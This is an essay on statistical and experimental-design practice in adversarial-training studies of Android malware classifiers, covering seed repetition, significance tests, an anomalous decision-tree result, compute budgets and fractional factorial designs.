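Bostani and colleagues question four assumptions, one of which is that "repeating experiments ensures reliable robustness". They argue that repetition takes too much compute for a large study and that chance can still affect the averages. They recommend fixing the seed for every random operation so that anyone with identical hardware and software gets the same model. They regard this as a way to isolate a factor's effect.

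Fixing the seed does make a run reproducible, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Let $y_{cs}$ be the robust accuracy of configuration $c$ trained with seed $s$:

$$y_{cs} = \mu_c + u_s + v_{cs}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the configuration's average over all seeds, $u_s$ is the luck that a seed gives every configuration, and $v_{cs}$ is the luck specific to one configuration with one seed. If two configurations $a$ and $b$ share a seed, their difference is

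$$y_{as} - y_{bs} = (\mu_a - \mu_b) + (v_{as} - v_{bs}).$$

Sharing the seed removes $u_s$ but leaves $v_{as} - v_{bs}$, which can't be separated from the true difference using only one seed. This remaining variation may be large, because a new perturbation bound changes the adversarial examples from the first batch onward and the two runs soon diverge. Bostani and colleagues mention that the F1 score of the same model varied between runs with identical bounds. They give this as a reason to fix the seed, but it also justifies repeating the run with different seeds.

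*Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) also relies on single runs with fixed seeds. It explains that its results are exactly reproducible but can't capture variation between runs, so it gives no confidence intervals.

Single runs can still be evidence of broad patterns. Bostani and colleagues found that PGD lowered the linear SVM's F1 score at many bounds and with both feature representations, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop in so many models. The results for individual settings are much less certain.

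McFadden and colleagues repeat every experiment over ten seeds and two training years. Using two years reduces the risk that a result depends on the year chosen. The use of ten seeds follows the advice in *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 66 security papers on reinforcement learning and found that 38 didn't discuss repeated runs or variation at all. *The Pitfalls* recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

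Even 20 runs can be too few to show whether a change helped. In one of the review's own experiments, a tool for finding web vulnerabilities found an average of 75.2% of them over 20 runs (95% interval 59.4–90.9%), and a redesigned version found 85.3% (76.7–94.0%). The review calls this a significant improvement, but if the two sets of runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −7 to 28 points, so the redesign may not have helped.

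McFadden and colleagues compare two methods using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences between matched pairs of results by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign. The smallest possible p-value with $n$ pairs is therefore $2/2^n$, which occurs when every difference has the same sign. With five pairs this is 0.063, so five seeds alone cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With ten pairs it is 0.002, below the 0.01 that McFadden and colleagues require.

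An interval should also include the uncertainty from the choice of test samples. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, does this with three seeds by adding two variances:

$$SE^2 = V_{\text{test}} + \frac{s^2}{3}$$

Suppose the standard error from the test malware is 1.6 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points. With three seeds, the 95% margin is about 14 points, partly because three results give a poor estimate of $s$. With ten seeds, it falls to about 5 points. Adding more seeds would help less and less, because it doesn't reduce $V_{\text{test}}$ unless the team also draws new test malware.

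### The decision tree at a bound of 55

One of Rubik's results shows why single runs are hard to interpret. Bostani and colleagues hardened three classifiers with PGD on RAMDA features and measured robust accuracy against PK-Greedy at three neighbouring bounds. The last column compares the result at the middle bound with the average of the other two.

| Classifier | Bound 50 | Bound 55 | Bound 60 | Middle result minus average of the others |
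|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55.7% | 58.6% | 57.8% | +1.9 |
| Linear SVM | 74.6% | 76.0% | 77.6% | −0.1 |
| Decision tree | 58.1% | 18.8% | 49.2% | −34.9 |

The tree lost 39 points when the bound rose from 50 to 55 features, then regained 30 when it rose to 60. The choice of 1,000 test samples can't explain this, since its margin of error is only a few points. Bostani and colleagues attribute the drop to the change in the bound. This is possible, but a failed training run seems more likely, because it is hard to see why a bound of 55 would be so much worse than both 50 and 60.

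Catastrophic overfitting is one known failure of this kind. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), it cut the robust accuracy of image models to 0% even on the training data, and *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that one training method can either succeed or fail. Both results are for neural networks, so the tree may have failed for another reason. For example, soft decision trees can get stuck when an early branch sends almost every app the same way.

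Bostani and colleagues also chose this range of bounds because the drop stood out. Their main experiment on bounds included 160 decision trees. If each had just a 1% chance of failing, the probability of at least one failure would be

$$1 - 0.99^{160} \approx 80\%.$$

To test the effect of the bound, researchers could train the tree with ten new seeds at each of the three bounds and attack all 30 models with the same limit of 55 features. They should leave out the original results, because those prompted the test. If the bound is responsible, most of the ten trees trained with a bound of 55 should score near 19%, and most of the others near 50% or 60%.

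The runs might also show that a bound of 55 makes failure more common without making it typical. Suppose four of the ten trees at 55 failed and none of the other 20 did. If the bound made no difference, all four failures would fall in that group less than 1% of the time. If only three trees failed, all three would be in that group 3% of the time. Researchers should report the share of failed runs as well as the average, since an average of 42% could mean that most trees were near 42% or that some were good and others failed.

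The cause of the drop matters less for Rubik's finding that the roughness of a decision boundary is a poor guide to robustness, because the trees' roughness barely changed across the three bounds (0.16, 0.13 and 0.17) while their robustness changed greatly.

Smaller effects need many more repeats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points at the 5% level, a team needs roughly

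$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

seeds per setting. With a standard deviation of 9 points, that is about 13 seeds for a 10-point difference and 52 for a 5-point difference.

### What the models cost

Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and ran over 3,000 evaluations on a machine with one A100 graphics processor, which took more than six months. Each model took between 4 and 140 hours to train. Six months is about 4,400 hours, so either most models took close to the minimum or several trained at once. These figures are useful because few papers give them. Abad and colleagues found that papers on defences against backdoors almost never report running time, memory use or the amount of computation required.

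Models hardened with realistic attacks take the most compute to train. A neural network hardened with PK-Greedy takes 15 hours per epoch even with the faster version of the attack, for which Bostani and colleagues calculated in advance how each modification changes the feature vector. The original version took over 200 seconds per adversarial example instead of about one, so an epoch would have taken about four months.

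Repeating all of Rubik with ten seeds would take roughly five years on the same machine, so the objection about computing time is reasonable. But repeating only the surprising results is feasible. The 30 decision trees would add 3% to the number of models and take four hours each, or five days in total.

McFadden and colleagues trained a similar number of models but allocated them differently. They combined seven classifiers, two training attacks and two sets of permitted modifications into 28 configurations, then repeated each with ten seeds in two training years, producing 560 hardened detectors. This repetition lets them put an interval around every result, but they cannot estimate the effect of the perturbation bound or the adversarial fraction.

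### Counting the configurations

Bostani and colleagues calculate that a full exploration of their settings would need 26,880 models:

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{datasets}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{features}} \times \underbrace{3}_{\text{classifiers}} \times \underbrace{28}_{\text{bounds}} \times \underbrace{10}_{\text{fractions}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{AE confidence}} \times \underbrace{4}_{\text{constraints}} = 26{,}880$$

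The multiplication is right, but the count includes the training attack twice. The two levels of AE confidence are JSMA and PGD, and the four levels of domain constraints are PK-Greedy, EvadeDroid, PGD and JSMA. A model hardened with one attack can't have JSMA as its confidence level and PGD as its constraint level. Counting the four attacks once gives

$$2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 28 \times 10 \times 4 = 13{,}440.$$

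At 1,000 models every six months, this would take almost seven years instead of more than 13. The full exploration is still impractical, as Bostani and colleagues conclude.

Their main experiment on the bound needed far fewer models because it used one fraction, two attacks and 20 bounds:

$$2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 20 \times 2 = 480$$

These 480 models can show how the bound interacts with the dataset, features, classifier, and choice of PGD or JSMA, but not any interaction with the fraction or with realistic training attacks.

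The same budget would cover five bounds with four seeds each. Bounds of 50, 55 and 60 probably have similar effects, so a team would lose little by skipping some of them, and it would learn how much each result varies across seeds.

### Four factors in eight runs

A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations of settings. Suppose a team wants to study four settings of a neural network: the training bound (20 or 80 features), the adversarial fraction (20% or 80%), the training attack (JSMA or PGD) and weight decay (weak or strong). Testing every combination would require 16 models.

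To halve that number, the team lists all eight combinations of bound, fraction and attack, treating 80 features, 80% and PGD as the high levels. It then uses strong weight decay whenever an odd number of these three settings is high. The team tests every model against the same attack. The results below are invented.

| Run | Bound | Fraction | Attack | Weight decay | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
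| 1 | 20 | 20% | JSMA | Weak | 46% |
| 2 | 80 | 20% | JSMA | Strong | 50% |
| 3 | 20 | 80% | JSMA | Strong | 46% |
| 4 | 80 | 80% | JSMA | Weak | 66% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% | PGD | Strong | 44% |
| 6 | 80 | 20% | PGD | Weak | 44% |
| 7 | 20 | 80% | PGD | Weak | 40% |
| 8 | 80 | 80% | PGD | Strong | 64% |

Every level appears in four runs, and each of those groups contains equal numbers of both levels of every other setting. The effect of the bound is therefore the average of runs 2, 4, 6 and 8 minus the average of the rest:

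$$\frac{50+66+44+64}{4} - \frac{46+46+44+40}{4} = 56 - 44 = 12$$

By the same calculation, the larger fraction adds 8 points, PGD subtracts 4 and strong weight decay adds 2. Each estimate uses all eight runs, comparing four models with the other four. Changing one setting at a time from a common baseline would take 20 runs to give comparisons of the same size, and would not measure interactions between the settings.

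Saving runs this way causes aliasing, which makes some effects impossible to tell apart. In these results, the larger bound adds 22 points at the 80% fraction but 2 at the 20% fraction, which suggests an interaction of 20 points. But PGD also appears to add 6 points with strong weight decay and subtract 14 with weak weight decay, which is also an interaction of 20 points. Both calculations compare the same two groups of runs, so they always give the same answer, and either interaction could be the real one.

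| Effect | Indistinguishable from |
|---|---|
| Bound × fraction | Attack × weight decay |
| Bound × attack | Fraction × weight decay |
| Bound × weight decay | Fraction × attack |
| Any single setting | The interaction of the other three |

Researchers usually accept this because they expect interactions among three or more factors to be small. This assumption is risky for adversarial training. Rubik reports a three-factor interaction in which whether PGD or JSMA hardens a model better depends on both the classifier and the feature representation. A team could avoid the assumption in this case by running a separate set of eight for each pair of classifier and feature representation.

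Running the other eight combinations would show which interaction is real. If the interaction is between bound and fraction, it would again be 20 points in those runs, while the apparent interaction between attack and weight decay would be −20 and cancel out when averaged with the first eight runs. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) shows that researchers can plan such a second stage in advance, provided that running it later doesn't change the results.

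*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used the same eight-run design to study four components of a coding agent. It also tested a combination outside those eight runs, the one expected to perform best based on the separate effects. In the malware example, that combination is a bound of 80, a fraction of 80%, JSMA and strong weight decay, and the team should train a classifier with these settings before recommending them.

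The design becomes more efficient with a fifth factor. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studied five on/off choices in training small language models, using 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. These runs can separate all five main effects and all ten pairwise interactions from one another, though each pairwise interaction is still mixed with the interaction among the other three factors. The second seed makes it possible to estimate random variation, which 16 single runs could not do because the model has 16 quantities to estimate.

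A project may not finish all its planned runs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) ran 167 of 242 planned configurations of a document-search system, enough to estimate 22 main effects and 28 interactions. But it dropped one option completely because preparing the data for each combination took about 14 hours. In a malware study, the realistic training attacks would be dropped first, so a team that cares about them should train the models that use them early.

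### Training years and a second stage

A block is a group of runs that share a condition that would otherwise affect the comparison, such as the training year in malware experiments. Suppose setting P detects 62% of attacked malware when trained on 2021 apps and 48% when trained on 2022 apps, while setting Q detects 55% and 41%. Within each year, P detects 7 percentage points more than Q. A team that trained P only on 2021 apps and Q only on 2022 apps would report a difference of 21 points.

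Ideally, every setting would appear in every year, as in the study by McFadden and colleagues. If the team has compute for only eight runs, it can train runs 1, 3, 6 and 8 on 2021 apps and the others on 2022 apps. Each year then contains two runs at every level of every setting, so the difference between years doesn't affect the main effects. However, the team can't estimate the interaction between bound and attack, because it can't be separated from the difference between years.

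Screening uses a low-compute first stage to decide which settings to run repeatedly. The plan below covers three classifiers and two feature representations, which make six pairs.

| Stage | Calculation | Hardened models |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-run design for each pair | 6 × 8 × 2 years | 96 |
| The other eight runs where an interaction is unclear, here for two pairs | 2 × 8 × 2 years | 32 |
| Two best settings for each pair, with ten new seeds | 6 × 2 × 10 × 2 years | 240 |
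| Total | | 368 |

This is fewer than the 480 models in Rubik's main experiment, and the final results would have intervals. The team would also need vanilla models with the same seeds and years, but these take less compute to train. The main weakness is that the first stage can miss modest effects. With 16 runs per pair and a standard deviation of 9 points, the standard error of a main effect is 4.5 points, so the team could easily miss a true effect of 5 points.

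The last stage needs new seeds because a setting can score best in the first stage by luck. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) shows this with detectors of unusual graphs. For two of them, choosing the checkpoint with the best test score improved the result for the seed used to choose it. With another seed, the same checkpoint did worse than the final model.

### Hundreds of comparisons

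Luck becomes a bigger problem as the number of comparisons grows. If 240 pairs of models had no true differences and a team tested each pair at the 5% level, it would expect 12 false findings. Researchers face the same problem without formal tests when they search hundreds of points on a graph for striking ones. If 480 equally robust models had scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would typically score about 9 points above average.

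*When Stillness Looks Fake* uses Holm's correction, which limits the chance of any false finding. For $m$ comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. A study that makes more comparisons can therefore need more seeds. With ten seeds, the Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below about 0.002, so no result could pass a correction for more than 25 comparisons. A hundred comparisons would need at least 12 seeds, and 480 would need at least 15.

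Testing fewer hypotheses often takes less compute than adding seeds. A team that wants to know whether PGD or JSMA hardens neural networks better could average the difference over all bounds for each seed, then run one test on those averages. It would no longer learn which attack is better at a specific bound, such as 55, but it would need only six seeds to have a chance of reaching the 5% level.
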